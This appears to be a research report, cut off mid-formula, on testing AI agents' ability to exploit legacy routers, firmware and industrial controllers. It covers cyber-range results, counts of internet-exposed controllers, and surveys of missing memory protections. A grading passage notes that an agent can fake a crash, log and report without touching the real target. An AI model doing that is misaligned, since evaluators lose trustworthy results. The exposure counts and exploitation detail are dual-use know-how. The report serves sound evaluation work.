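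The agents first identified the open-source projects inside the firmware. They then checked whether known flaws in those projects were still present, looked for new ones in the public source code, and checked whether the device could reach the faulty code. This supports the argument that knowledge of modern software carries over. When Bajaj and colleagues asked an agent to find flaws in the firmware without this link to public code or a way to check its ideas, its guesses were often wrong.

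Checking the agents' ideas often required hardware. One agent asked the researchers to buy a device for recording Bluetooth traffic, suggested brands and models, and needed someone to handle the equipment. In one case, an agent reported an encryption flaw, then withdrew the finding when the recorded traffic showed that the device never used the flawed code. An agent with only the firmware file would probably have missed the mistake.

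The agents also depended on tools that turn compiled code into something closer to source code. Without these tools, they were less effective on firmware, partly because raw compiled code took up too much of the limited text a model can consider at once. This is consistent with Kimi K3's poor results on the compiled programs in CyberBinGym.

Someone who wants to attack a particular router can give an agent the human help it needs, such as buying equipment. But the need for that help makes it harder to run such research on hundreds of device models at once, which is easy with open-source software that anyone can download.

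### Cooling Tower: an industrial network

Nearly all of the evidence so far concerns routers and cameras. The main public test for industrial systems is AISI's Cooling Tower, a cyber range, or simulated network in which an attacker must complete a series of steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

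In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial cyber range. It had just become the first model to finish AISI's other range, The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower. The failure therefore revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment, or about whether skill on ordinary networks carries over to industrial ones.

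By May, AISI had received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, the first time any model had completed Cooling Tower. At least one model could therefore handle the industrial steps as well as the IT steps, but three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

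Both ranges are easier to attack than many real networks because the attacker starts with network access, no one is defending the network, and actions that would set off alarms carry no penalty. This matters less for Cooling Tower if it is meant to represent neglected industrial sites, some of which have little monitoring. But a single simulated plant cannot represent the variety of controllers in use, and completing the range does not show that a model can write a new exploit for a controller's firmware.

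Few later results are public. The UK AISI / CAISI assessment of Kimi K3 in July covered The Last Ones, where Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, but it gave no result for Cooling Tower. As of October 26, 2026, no AISI post had a title reporting a newer score. Models have improved greatly since May, so three in ten is probably well below what the best models can now do.

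### A stronger model on real products

GPT-6 Astra provides a more recent test of whether success carries over, because it has a perfect score on ExploitBench. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the model's results on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge gives the model an objective, such as changing data it should not be able to change, but has no planted flaw and no suggested route. Irregular groups the challenges by how difficult it expects them to be.

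| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Elite | Challenges solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14% | 15% | 17% | 0% | 34 of 226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 30% | 39% | 0% | 86 of 226 |

A model that succeeds on difficult targets may still fail on easier ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Astra also failed 37% of the Easy challenges, despite its perfect score on a hardened JavaScript engine.

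The comparison is imperfect because ExploitBench provides the flaw and its patch, while FrontierCyber often requires the model to find a flaw first. Irregular's difficulty ratings are also predictions, some of which may be wrong, and they reflect more than how well a product is protected. The published results do not separate hardware from software. Even so, the figures show that a model that beats a hard target will not necessarily beat every target that experts rank as easier.

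### Which legacy tasks a test needs

Skill at reasoning about memory seems to carry over fairly well, as does knowledge of open-source code. The evidence is weaker for the work of getting an unfamiliar device running, understanding it without documentation and checking results on hardware. Testers can measure these abilities separately by including several kinds of task:

- A running service from real router firmware, with a known memory error and few mitigations. The model receives the compiled program but no source code, and succeeds only if it gains control. Testing the same flaw in a version built for a PC would show how much the different processor matters.
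- The same firmware as a file, which the model must unpack and run itself. A model that succeeds on the running service but fails here has a problem with preparation rather than with exploits.
- A physical device that the model can reach only over a network, to represent an attacker who has found one online or bought one.
- Flaws that involve no memory error, such as a missing login check. These make up a third of ReproBench, and commands inserted into input make up another third. A test of V8 says little about either.
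- An industrial controller with its own communication protocol, scored separately from the ordinary network around it. Cooling Tower's April result shows why, since a model can fail the whole range without ever reaching the industrial part.

Testing against a running service is the most direct check of the carry-over assumption, because the testers have removed the practical obstacles. If a model does well on hardened browsers but badly on this task, its skill at writing exploits does not carry over to the device. If it fails only when it has to prepare the target itself, an attacker who has the device may be able to get around the problem.

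Building these targets is slow. Testers must find the exact firmware version that has the flaw, and manufacturers may have removed it or limited downloads to certain countries. Testers then face the same rehosting problems the agents did. Bajaj and colleagues note that emulating firmware takes substantial effort and that testing on physical devices is slow and limited by how many are available. If a device crashes during a test, testers also need a reliable way to restart it and may have to reinstall its firmware before the next attempt.

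Grading needs more care than for ordinary software. An agent can imitate a flaw and produce a crash, a log and a persuasive report without touching the real target. On a prepared target, testers can prevent this by hiding a secret value inside the device, much as ExploitGym does. When the agent has to set up the target itself, testers need to keep the firmware file and a full record of the run, and check that the program that crashed came from that firmware.

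The choice of devices can also bias the result. He and colleagues included only flaws whose firmware was still obtainable, which is sensible for a repeatable benchmark. This requirement probably excludes many of the oldest devices, whose makers have closed or taken down their download pages. Testers who want to include them may have to buy second-hand equipment and copy the firmware from it.

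## Counting the legacy systems that attackers can reach

To estimate harm, a tester who has built router and controller targets should weight each kind by the number of similar systems that attackers can reach. The most direct evidence of that number comes from internet-wide scans, in which a program tries public addresses and records which systems respond. Several companies publish counts from these scans for industrial control systems, the computers that run pumps, power equipment and the heating in large buildings. Recent totals range from about 68,000 to 180,000, partly because the companies count different things.

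### How a scan becomes a count

Durumeric, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Censys*, describe how the scanning company of that name does it.

1. The scanner sends a short connection request to each address. Every address has about 65,000 numbered ports, each of which can lead to a different service. Censys tries roughly 200 of them across the internet every day, but a full pass over all ports takes nine months.
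2. Where something answers, the scanner works out which protocol (set of communication rules) the service uses and completes that protocol's opening exchange. An open port proves little, because any program can use any port.
3. The scanner compares the reply with more than 10,000 known patterns to identify the product and version. Some devices make this easy. Controllers that use EtherNet/IP, a common industrial protocol, can give their model and firmware version to anyone who asks, without a login, as Censys' *Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLC Exposure* (2026) explains.
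4. The scanner checks each service again at least once a day. If a service stops answering, Censys tries from its other locations (it scans from Chicago, Frankfurt and Hong Kong) and deletes the entry after 72 hours.
5. An analyst decides what to count, merges duplicates and removes decoys. These decoys, known as honeypots, imitate real controllers so that researchers can watch attackers.

Skipping the second step can greatly inflate a count. In August 2024, a search for CODESYS, a widely used type of controller software, returned about 216,000 results on Shodan, the oldest of the scanning search engines. Durumeric and colleagues could confirm only 2,600. Shodan had searched replies from one port for the words "operating" and "system", which matched hundreds of thousands of ordinary web services. Censys reported 2,700 results, of which 2,500 were confirmed. The comparison comes from a competitor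 of Shodan, but it found slightly more genuine CODESYS systems in Shodan's results than in those from Censys.

Decoys are harder to remove, because a good one looks like a real system. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) examines how many exposed industrial systems are decoys. According to SC Media's *Elevated cyberattack exposure of ICS instances found*, the share was almost 15% in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. If the share can change that much in nine months, a tester should not use an old decoy share to correct a new count.

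Scans also miss real systems. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys detects 98% of services on the ten most popular ports but only 62% across all ports. They say their data understate the total because Censys removes services that stop responding faster than it finds new ones on unusual ports.

*Assessing the Use of Insecure ICS Protocols via IXP Network Traffic Analysis* (2020) compared Shodan's results with the industrial traffic passing through an internet exchange point, where networks connect to each other. The traffic revealed 168 industrial hosts and Shodan listed 440, but only two appeared in both. Another 72 of Shodan's hosts sent traffic, but none of it was recognisably industrial. They may have been mislabelled, or may have sent industrial traffic too rarely for the researchers to notice.

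### The main counts

In early 2026, Censys (2026) found an average of 134,000 hosts, the figure most often quoted that year. A host here is a machine or group of machines that answers at one internet address. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) gives monthly totals from the security company Bitsight. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (Rodda and Mavroudis, 2025) used Shodan and found far fewer.

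| Source | Count | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | about 134,000 | distinct hosts running industrial control services or related tools | early 2026, average |
| Umbelino | about 170,000 | different addresses in a month, 13 protocols | 2025, after a January peak |
| Umbelino | about 180,000 | different addresses in a month, 15 protocols | 2025 |
| Rodda and Mavroudis | 68,243 | search results on Shodan, 15 protocols | published August 2025 |

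Bitsight's figure of 170,000 is a count of addresses, though people often describe it as a count of devices. A device that changes address twice in a month can appear three times. Umbelino says such changes are common in industrial equipment and therefore prefers monthly totals to yearly ones. Bitsight removes the decoys it recognises, but some remain.

In late August, Censys removed hosts that were probably not real industrial devices from its count, which also changed the regional trends. In the earlier version, reported in eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (2026), Asia's share of the total rose from 22.9% in 2024 to 27% in 2026. The corrected shares are 22% and 25%. The full report, published on October 14, kept the total of roughly 134,000, about 4% more than in 2024 (Censys, 2026). Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The internet's attack surface moves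 at very different speeds* that the oldest software versions online had barely declined.

Older Censys figures count different things. Censys (2024) reported 145,000 exposed industrial services, but one host can run several services, so the 134,000 hosts counted in 2026 do not show a decline. Which industries are included matters even more. Censys' *Research Report* (2024) found over 40,000 industrial devices in the United States, but only 18,000 when building controls were excluded. A figure closer to 18,000 suits a tester interested in water and power.

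About 70% of the 134,000 hosts are on consumer and mobile networks, according to Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026). Many are in places such as pump houses and substations, where a mobile connection may be the only option. Their IP addresses are then registered to the telephone company rather than the owner. An analyst therefore often cannot tell whether a controller runs a city's water supply or a greenhouse, and cannot give the water supply's controller more weight.

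Some counts change for no known reason. Censys's *ICS & Iran, Part 2* (2026) reports that the number of exposed Niagara systems, which are used to manage buildings, rose from about 43,000 in June 2025 to over 62,000 in September, then fell to about 40,000 by March 2026. The rise equals about a seventh of Censys's worldwide total, so a tester who used the September figure would have given building controls much more weight than one who used the June or March figure.

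### Why counts of Rockwell controllers differ

After attacks on US water utilities in July 2026, several organizations counted the Rockwell Automation controllers reachable from the internet. WaterISAC's *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026) summarised the results for utilities as a range of 1,512 to about 4,148 US devices, but the upper figure is worldwide. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) places 2,945 of those 4,148 hosts in the United States. The highest US figure of the year is 3,891, from Censys' April report, *Iranian-Affiliated APT Targeting of Rockwell/Allen-Bradley PLCs* (2026).

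The security company Forescout (2026) published a count from Shodan. In *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks*, written for the security company Flare, Cheek (2026) also used Shodan and investigated why the totals disagree.

| Source | Date | US hosts | Hosts worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | April 7 | 3,891 | 5,219 |
| Censys | July 30 | 2,945 | 4,148 |
| Forescout, from Shodan | August 3 | 2,844 | 4,407 |
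| Cheek, from Shodan | July–August | 1,610 | not given |
| Cheek, without decoys | July–August | 1,512 | not given |
| Cheek, without decoys, collected over a month | July–August | 2,810 | not given |

The wording of the search greatly affected the number of hosts found. Cheek searched Shodan for a product description and found 1,610 US hosts. Cheek suspected that Shodan either missed some of the hosts in Censys's total or received their replies without giving them a product label. Forescout's count supports the second explanation, because Forescout searched Shodan for the manufacturer's name and found 2,844, 3% below Censys's total.

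Cheek removed decoys, which lowered the count from 1,610 to 1,512. Forty-two of the supposed controllers had the same serial number, and all 42 were on rented cloud servers. Cheek therefore excluded hosts on cloud networks, which removed 83, and any serial number that appeared on eight or more unrelated hosts, which removed 11 more. The published total is four lower than these exclusions imply. Removing decoys lowered the overall count by only 6%, but it lowered the count for one product family, ControlLogix, by more than a third. Censys's total still included hosts labeled as decoys in its own data.

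The time window made a bigger difference. A single collection found 1,512 hosts, while a month of collecting found 2,810. Most of the extra devices had been offline during the single collection. Changing addresses cannot explain the increase, because only 28 of 2,623 devices identified by serial number and model appeared at more than one address. Umbelino's warning about changing addresses does not seem to apply to these controllers, though it may still be right for other countries and products.

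Cheek also describes three problems that affect nearly all of the published totals:

- Several addresses can belong to one site. In a sample of 434 US hosts, Cheek merged neighbouring addresses and was left with 285 groups, or one for every 1.52 hosts. The largest group had 19 hosts. Forescout found a similar group of 15 in one Minnesota city, with adjacent addresses, similar serial numbers and identical map coordinates.
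- The host that answers is often a mobile modem with the controller behind it. Of 4,131 hosts in Censys's data, 1,503 (36%) ran the management software of two modem brands. The controller is still reachable, but an attacker has two different devices to choose from, and a test would need a separate target for each.
- The oldest Rockwell controllers do not use EtherNet/IP. A search for their older protocol found 41 US hosts, 34 of which were missing from the main data. The number is small, but these are exactly the legacy systems that a weighting is supposed to include.

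None of this fully explains why Censys's US count fell by 24% between April and July. Owners may have disconnected their controllers, more devices may have been offline on the later date, or the scanner's coverage may have changed. The longer-term decline looks real, as Forescout's Shodan data show a 47% fall worldwide between March 2020 and June 2026.

### What a scan cannot see

Scans miss systems that an attacker can reach only from inside a network. Rodda and Mavroudis describe industrial sites that rely on a protected perimeter because changing the equipment itself would cost too much. Once an intruder gets inside, perhaps through an office computer, the controllers may have little protection of their own. A scan count therefore gives a lower limit on the number of reachable systems, but no estimate of how much higher the true number is.

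Shared addresses hide more devices from scans. A household or small business usually has one public address for all its equipment, so a scan reaches only what the router lets through. Durumeric and colleagues do not try to reach the devices behind the router. Cheek notes that outside scans also cannot reach the private networks that mobile companies offer for equipment.

Many devices that do answer give little information. Modbus, the most common industrial protocol in the Shodan data, has an optional request for a device's identity. Rodda and Mavroudis found that about a fifth of Modbus devices gave a useful answer, but nearly all of those left out the firmware version, and some gave only the manufacturer's name. EtherNet/IP devices almost always reported their model, and many also reported their version. An analyst who counts only devices with a known version will therefore include many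 EtherNet/IP devices, such as Rockwell controllers, and very few Modbus devices, even though Modbus is more common.

A system's model name is sometimes enough to identify it as legacy, even when its version is unknown. For example, Rockwell discontinued the MicroLogix 1100 in April 2022, and Forescout found 349 of them online, including 168 in the United States. But a scan does not normally show which mitigations a device has, so a scan alone cannot separate the reachable systems that are protected from those that are not.

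### Other ways to estimate the installed base

Four other kinds of data can fill some of the gaps, each with a bias of its own.

Sales figures include devices that scans cannot detect, but they count devices sold, not devices still running. Suppose a company has sold 10,000 controllers a year for 20 years. If each lasts ten years, 100,000 are in use, compared with 200,000 if each lasts 20. Umbelino says industrial hardware can stay in service for 20 to 30 years. An analyst who assumes a shorter life will leave the oldest devices out of the estimate.

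Update telemetry, the record of devices that contact their manufacturer for updates, gives exact software versions and is excellent for browsers and phones. It misses devices that are cut off from the internet, have automatic updates turned off or never had an update service, so it is biased towards modern, well-maintained systems.

Asset inventories, the lists that organizations keep of their own equipment, are the best source for devices behind a firewall, but they are rarely complete. WaterISAC warns that outside contractors installed much of the exposed equipment at utilities without adding it to the utility's inventory. Organizations with good inventories probably also maintain their equipment better, so a sample of their inventories would make the installed base look newer and safer than it is.

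Published figures for operating-system share often come from website visits, so they measure which systems people use to browse the web. They leave out routers and controllers that never open a web page, and they rarely include old servers.

When no total exists, analysts sometimes use a stand-in. Umbelino divides the number of exposures by industrial energy use. By those figures, Portugal has 1,100 exposures and uses 86 terawatt-hours, or about 13 exposures per terawatt-hour. The United Kingdom has 2,600 exposures and uses 814 terawatt-hours, or about three per terawatt-hour. This ratio helps to compare countries but doesn't give a number of devices, and it makes places with energy-intensive heavy industry look safer than they may be.

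For systems behind firewalls, the most promising approach may be to combine site audits with a national count of such sites. Auditors could count the controllers at a random sample of sites, including those missing from the inventory. Multiplying the average per site by the national count would give an estimate that doesn't depend on scans or the owners' records.

### Stating a count as a range

A count is ready to use in a calculation when it states the unit, products, place, period, search method and exclusions. Cheek's estimate nearly meets this standard. Starting from Censys's 2,945 hosts, Cheek estimates that between 1,600 and 2,100 separate Rockwell installations in the United States are reachable at any given moment. Grouping addresses into larger blocks gives the lower figure, and dividing the host count by 1.4, the smallest correction Cheek considers safe, gives the upper figure.

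This range does not appear to exclude decoys. If they make up 6% of Censys's hosts, as they did in Cheek's data, removing them lowers the range to about 1,500 to 2,000. The statement would then be: "1,500 to 2,000 US sites where at least one Rockwell device answered an EtherNet/IP request on July 30, 2026, with neighbouring addresses merged and an estimated 6% removed as decoys." Sites that only an intruder inside the network could reach need a separate range, which will probably be much wider.

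The counting period should match the time an attacker has to search. An attacker who can keep looking for a month will find devices that were offline on July 30. Cheek's monthly collection was 1.86 times the size of its single collection. If sites go on and offline at the same rate as individual hosts, about 2,800 to 3,700 sites would be reachable over a month. That range seems better for estimating harm, since few attackers have only one day.

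Every target class has to be counted in the same unit, because a counting error changes the weights unless it inflates all classes by the same factor. Censys's July data contain 4,148 Rockwell hosts and 4,117 Siemens S7-1200 controllers, so a weighting with only these two classes would give each about half. If every Rockwell site had 1.52 addresses and every Siemens site had one, counting sites instead would reduce the Rockwell share to 40%. The searches also differ in scope, since the Rockwell search covers the manufacturer's EtherNet/IP devices and the Siemens search covers a single model. The Schneider Electric figure in the same data, 2,072, includes all of that company's hardware, so a tester would have to narrow the search to get a count of controllers.

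## Which devices have memory protections, and how fast that changes

Scans rarely show which mitigations a device has, so researchers examine its firmware. Their surveys show that most routers, cameras and smaller gadgets lack several protections that desktop computers have had for years. The surveys also show little improvement over time, so a new device can still be unprotected.

### How researchers measure adoption

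The 2022 study by Yu and colleagues followed four steps, and most other surveys work in a similar way.

1. Collect the firmware. The team's software searched the websites of 38 vendors and downloaded 18,020 firmware images, the files that vendors publish for updating their devices. The images dated from 1998 to 2021.
2. Unpack it. An image is usually a compressed bundle that contains the kernel and a set of program files. The team's tools opened 10,685 images (59.3%). Of the rest, 4,277 were encrypted or did not use Linux, and the tools recognised nothing in the other 3,058.
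3. Check each of the roughly three million program files for marks that a mitigation leaves behind.
4. Run the same checks on an ordinary computer system for comparison. The team used 34,000 program files from Debian.

Each mitigation can be identified from the program's file. A program with stack canaries refers to a function that stops the program if a canary has changed. For non-executable memory, the file's header has an entry that marks the stack, where functions keep their temporary data, as non-executable. For address randomization, the header shows whether the program can run from any address. The file's layout shows whether it has read-only relocation tables. The fifth mitigation in the study, Fortify Source, replaces risky copying functions with versions that check sizes, and the program refers to those versions by name.

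For kernels, the team instead looked for the version number and, where available, the build settings. A kernel older than a mitigation cannot include it.

### Why a mark does not prove protection

Some mitigations work only if the rest of the system supports them. Building a program to run from any address doesn't protect it if the operating system always loads it at the same one. Yu and colleagues note that a device can also turn off kernel address randomization as it starts, and that checking the file would not reveal this.

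A protection can also be present but badly implemented. Binarly's *Missing Mitigations* (2025) describes examples in start-up firmware, the software that runs before the operating system on PCs and servers. Some firmware used a stack canary with a fixed value, which an attacker could know in advance. In other modules, the function that should stop the program when a canary changes did nothing. Nearly every firmware image had a setting that should prevent modules from running data as code, but 68% of the modules it should have covered did not meet a technical requirement for it to work. A survey that checked only the setting would have reported almost complete adoption.

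Hardware support can fail too. *Ground Truth*, a talk by Thompson, Zatko and Carstens (January 2019), reported that an old flaw in Linux's support for MIPS processors, which are common in routers, let attackers bypass non-executable memory on all Linux devices with these processors. Attempts to fix the flaw then created a way to bypass address randomization.

All of these problems make devices look better protected than they are, but other errors make them look less protected. Standard tools missed the canaries in hundreds of files that Yu and colleagues examined, so the team wrote its own checks. Some of the unprotected files may also be programs that the device never runs. Only a test on the running device can settle whether it is protected. *Large-scale analysis in firmware images security using Embedded Binary Analysis Tool* (Panagiotou, 2024) describes the marks in a survey of more than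 22,000 unpacked images as indications only, because nobody checked them on real devices.

### Routers, cameras and other Linux devices

The table shows the percentage of program files with each mark in the study by Yu and colleagues. The second column weights every vendor equally, however many files it published.

| Mitigation | All device files | Average across vendors | Routers | Debian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
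| Non-executable stack | 76.2% | 41.5% | 58.5% | 99.7% |
| Stack canaries | 29.7% | 10.7% | 4.1% | 85.3% |
| Fortify Source | 22.5% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 55.6% |
| Read-only relocation tables | 18.3% | 5.2% | 8.0% | 98.1% |
| Address randomization | 11.6% | 16.5% | 11.0% | 94.0% |

The 29.7% rate for stack canaries poorly represents a typical device because more than half of the files came from two network storage makers, Synology and QNAP, which used canaries much more than most vendors. Without their files, the rate falls to 3.3%. The router column is a better guide for a tester building a typical router target.

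Vendors differ widely in their use of canaries. AVM had them in 81.5% of its files, while 11 vendors had none. Moxa, which makes industrial networking equipment, had them in 39.3%, compared with 1.3% for ASUS and 0.4% for D-Link. Industrial equipment is therefore not always less protected than household equipment, although the study does not give separate rates for industrial controllers.

Kernels were even less protected. Only 159 of 2,831 kernels (5.6%) had stack canaries, and none of the 2,062 that the team could check had address randomization. Most were too old; on average, vendors built their firmware around a kernel released more than five years earlier.

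Programs with known flaws were no better protected than others. Yu and colleagues found 1,360 files from 369 devices that contained a publicly known flaw in software supplied by the chip company Realtek. Only 3.5% of those files had stack canaries and 2.5% supported address randomization.

Panagiotou used a larger and somewhat later collection, with 33 vendors and more than 5,000 products, and found higher rates of protection. Among the main vendors, non-executable memory was nearly universal, and about 60% of files supported address randomization. The share of files with canaries ranged from a low percentage to 40% for Netgear, where Yu and colleagues had found only 2.2%.

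The studies differ in both their samples and their methods. Panagiotou left out files for which the evidence was unclear, which could raise the rates. The address randomization figures may also cover different kinds of file. Yu and colleagues counted only standalone programs and excluded shared libraries, which can normally run from any address. Libraries made up about 60% of the files in Panagiotou's collection, so if that figure includes them, they could explain most of the difference. Until someone repeats both methods on the same firmware, a tester should treat the rate for Netgear as a range from 2% to 40%.

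### Microcontrollers and start-up firmware

Many connected devices, such as fitness bands and smart locks, are too small to run Linux. They use microcontrollers, cheap chips that combine a processor and a little memory. Nino, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unveiling IoT Security in Reality* that these devices easily outnumber those that run Linux, but that their makers rarely publish the firmware on a website.

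The team therefore looked in phone apps, because many small devices get their updates through one. From 40,675 Android apps, it collected 8,432 confirmed firmware images, of which 3,692 were different from each other. They covered seven known processor architectures and two proprietary ones. The team checked mitigations only on 2,631 images for Arm processors:

- Three images (0.11%) had stack canaries.
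- Forty-one (1.56%) used the memory protection unit, the part of the chip that can stop data from running as code and keep the kernel separate from other programs.
- None used TrustZone, which isolates sensitive code, or a newer feature that keeps the stack within a set limit.

The last two features need newer chips, but compilers can add canaries on ordinary ones. Developers leave canaries out partly because they don't know about this option. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025) reports interviews with people who had built microcontroller systems for security competitions. One wrongly believed that canaries were not normally available on such systems, and another did not know that a compiler could insert them automatically. If people who enter security competitions don't know this, many ordinary product developers probably don't either.

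These devices would make up most of a count of everything in use. They should make up a much smaller share of the systems that attackers can reach over the internet, because most connect only to a nearby phone.

Start-up firmware often lacks memory protections, even though it sits underneath some of the best-protected software in use. Binarly scanned 5,477 recently released firmware images from a dozen large makers of PCs and servers, including Dell, HP and Lenovo. Of more than 2.3 million modules, 2,674 (0.12%) had stack canaries. Only 9.38% of images had a correct policy for non-executable memory, and 6% had a guard against the stack growing into neighbouring memory. The shared code on which makers base their firmware does not include address randomization. Binarly sells the scanning product it used, so it has an interest in bad results, but the rates are so low that even with a large error,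 most of the firmware would still lack these protections.

A new laptop can therefore have a hardened browser, a hardened operating system and unprotected start-up firmware, so testers need to classify each layer separately. Start-up firmware adds little to the number of targets reachable from the internet, since an attacker usually needs access to the machine first.

### Whether new devices are better protected

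The Cyber Independent Testing Lab, a small non-profit, assembled one of the longest records, covering 4,956 firmware versions that 22 vendors released for 1,294 products between 2003 and 2019. *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices* (Schneier, 2019) reports that the lab found no vendor with a positive trend, and that updates removed protections more often than they added them. In one case described in Decipher's *Data shows IoT security is moving backward*, a 2017 update for a line of Ubiquiti wireless access points removed address randomization and reduced the share of program files with stack canaries from about 70% to almost zero. The lab's lead engineer, Parker Thompson, guessed that such losses happen when a developer adds a new library, finds that it doesn't work with a protection and switches the protection off.

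An earlier sample from the same lab gave a more mixed result. Thompson and colleagues found that many protections were more common in firmware from 2018 than in firmware from 2012, although address randomization was less common. The two findings can both be true because firmware for newer types of processor tends to have more protections, so the average can rise as vendors change processors, even if no vendor improves its practices.

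Yu and colleagues found that the share of files with non-executable stacks rose from almost none before 2010 to nearly all around 2021, mainly because vendors moved to newer kernels. The other protections for ordinary programs showed no such trend. Among 699 products with several firmware versions, the share of files with canaries rose in 83, fell in 121 and stayed the same in the rest. Of about 280,000 individual program files that the team followed from one version to the next, 99.7% neither gained nor lost canaries.

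Later evidence is consistent with this but thinner. The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE (2022) found that home routers had about the same level of these protections in 2022 as in 2020. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (May 2026) reported that most programs on one Holy Stone drone lacked canaries, read-only relocation tables and support for address randomization. One drone is weak evidence about the market. However, its missing canaries were not due to an old tool, because its maker used a 2018 version of Buildroot, a common tool for assembling Linux firmware that has fully supported canaries since 2013.

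*Time Will Tell* (Vetrivel, van Eeten and Gañán, 2026) analyzed a European consumer association's security tests of 428 cameras, printers and smart speakers. The tests covered matters such as passwords and updates rather than memory protections. Ratings showed no trend for cameras released from 2016 to 2024 or for speakers released from 2019 to 2023, and they fell for printers. Manufacturers often added a feature to one model and dropped it from the next. This is only indirect evidence about memory protections, but it weakens the assumption that they improve steadily.

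Desktop Linux shows that faster change is possible. Yu, Del Nin and colleagues (2022), in *An In-Depth Analysis on Adoption of Attack Mitigations in Embedded Devices*, cite a rate of 23% for address randomization in Ubuntu's 2016 desktop release. In the July 2019 Debian release that they measured, the rate was 94%. The comparison is rough because these are different systems, but both projects can rebuild nearly all of their software with new settings.

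Device makers often can't do that, because they reuse program files that someone else built. Only 8.9% of the files that Yu and colleagues collected were unique within a vendor's products, and vendors also shared thousands of files with each other. Speed and program size may matter too. On a small test computer, the five protections together slowed programs by 10.9% and made them 17.3% larger.

Because of this reuse, a few suppliers could also improve many products at once by changing their default settings. Binarly found that makers of start-up firmware rarely alter the defaults in the shared code. Those defaults include a correct policy for non-executable memory on Arm machines, and every Arm image in the sample had a correct policy. A February 2025 change to the shared code turned on properly random canaries for most types of machine, but Binarly expects it to take months or years to reach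 products.

### From firmware files to devices in use

These surveys all count published firmware files, so a vendor that publishes many versions affects the results more than one that publishes few, however many devices each has sold. In the collection by Yu and colleagues, for example, one project contributed 692 images for seven products, while Supermicro contributed 187 images for 186 products. *Mens Sana In Corpore Sano* (2024), which proposes rules for building firmware collections, warns that it is often unclear what such collections represent. Nino and colleagues also caution that their image counts may not match the number of chips shipped.

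To correct for this, an analyst needs the number of units in use for each model:

unprotected share = (units in use of all unprotected models) ÷ (units in use of all models).

Suppose a vendor has published 20 firmware versions for a protected router with 100,000 units in use, and one version for an unprotected router with five million. Then 95% of its firmware versions are for the protected router, but only 2% of its routers in use are protected.

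The mix of brands matters in the same way. At the canary rates above, if half of a country's routers were AVM and half were Netgear, the average router would have canaries in 42% of its program files. In a country where a tenth were AVM and the rest Netgear, the average would be 10%. A single worldwide rate would be wrong for both countries.

The analyst also has to decide when a device model counts as unprotected. An average of 30% could mean that three devices in ten are fully protected, or that every device has canaries in three programs out of ten. The second situation may be little better than having no canaries, because an attacker needs only one weak program that accepts data from the network. For example, Binarly found that a Supermicro server's firmware had canaries in 19 modules, mostly device drivers, but not in two networking modules that had been affected by known flaws. Classifying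 a device by the programs that handle outside data is therefore better than using an average over all its files.

Reuse makes this work easier, because once an analyst has checked a file, the result applies to every device that contains it. Panagiotou extracted 13.7 million program files, but fewer than one million were distinct.

Unit numbers are harder to get because scans and sales figures are each incomplete. The firmware on a device may also be older than the version on the vendor's website. Where these data are missing, a range shows the uncertainty better than a survey's average. For canaries on home routers, the range could be from the 4% that Yu and colleagues found to the 40% that Panagiotou found for Netgear.

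### Memory tagging, CHERI and memory-safe code

The figures for protected devices are even less complete. Nobody appears to have published the share of phones or computers in use that have memory tagging switched on.

Apple has the clearest policy. It lists always-on memory tagging for the iPhone 17, the iPhone Air, and all other devices with an A19 or M5 processor or later, including recent Macs. The protection covers the system more fully than apps. In *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards*, the GrapheneOS project, which makes a privacy-focused version of Android, says that user-installed apps get the protection only if their developers opt in.

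Counting the devices whose chips support memory tagging is not enough to establish how many use it. Google's Pixel phones have had the hardware since the Pixel 8 in October 2023, but GrapheneOS reports that Google's own version of Android never used it by default. Android 16 uses it for a few processes only if the owner turns on Advanced Protection Mode, so most Pixel owners have had memory tagging hardware that their phones didn't use.

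The Pixel 11 came out in August 2026 without support for memory tagging, and the GrapheneOS developers concluded that the hardware was almost certainly missing. They found it in September, according to *The Pixel 11 may not be a lost cause for GrapheneOS* (Keverenge, 2026). *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that a Google update enabled the feature in December. An analyst who classified the phone by its specifications or software at launch would have had to change the entry within four months.

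CHERI's share of devices in use must be close to zero, since its first chips for small devices are so new. There seem to be no public sales figures. A tester estimating present harm can leave CHERI devices out of the weighting for now.

There also appears to be no industry-wide figure for the share of new code written in memory-safe languages. Even a good figure would not show how much of a device's code is memory-safe, because new code is only part of what the device runs. If a vendor replaces a tenth of its code in a new model and writes half of the replacement in Rust, the new Rust code would make up only 5% of the model's code. The kernel and most of the reused programs would still be in C.

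A reader commented under Schneier's post that a vendor could rewrite its software in a memory-safe language and still score badly in firmware surveys, because the surveys measure protections that such code needs less. This probably has little effect on surveys of older devices, but it could matter more as vendors adopt these languages.

### How fast replacement changes the installed base

Since updates rarely add mitigations to Linux devices, the installed base improves mainly when owners replace old devices with better ones. A simple model shows how long this takes. Let *a* be the share of new units that are protected, and let *L* be the average number of years that a unit stays in use. Each year, owners retire 1/*L* of all units and buy the same number of new ones. If *p* is the protected share of units in use, it changes at a rate of (*a* − *p*)/*L* per year. Starting from zero, the protected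 share after *t* years is

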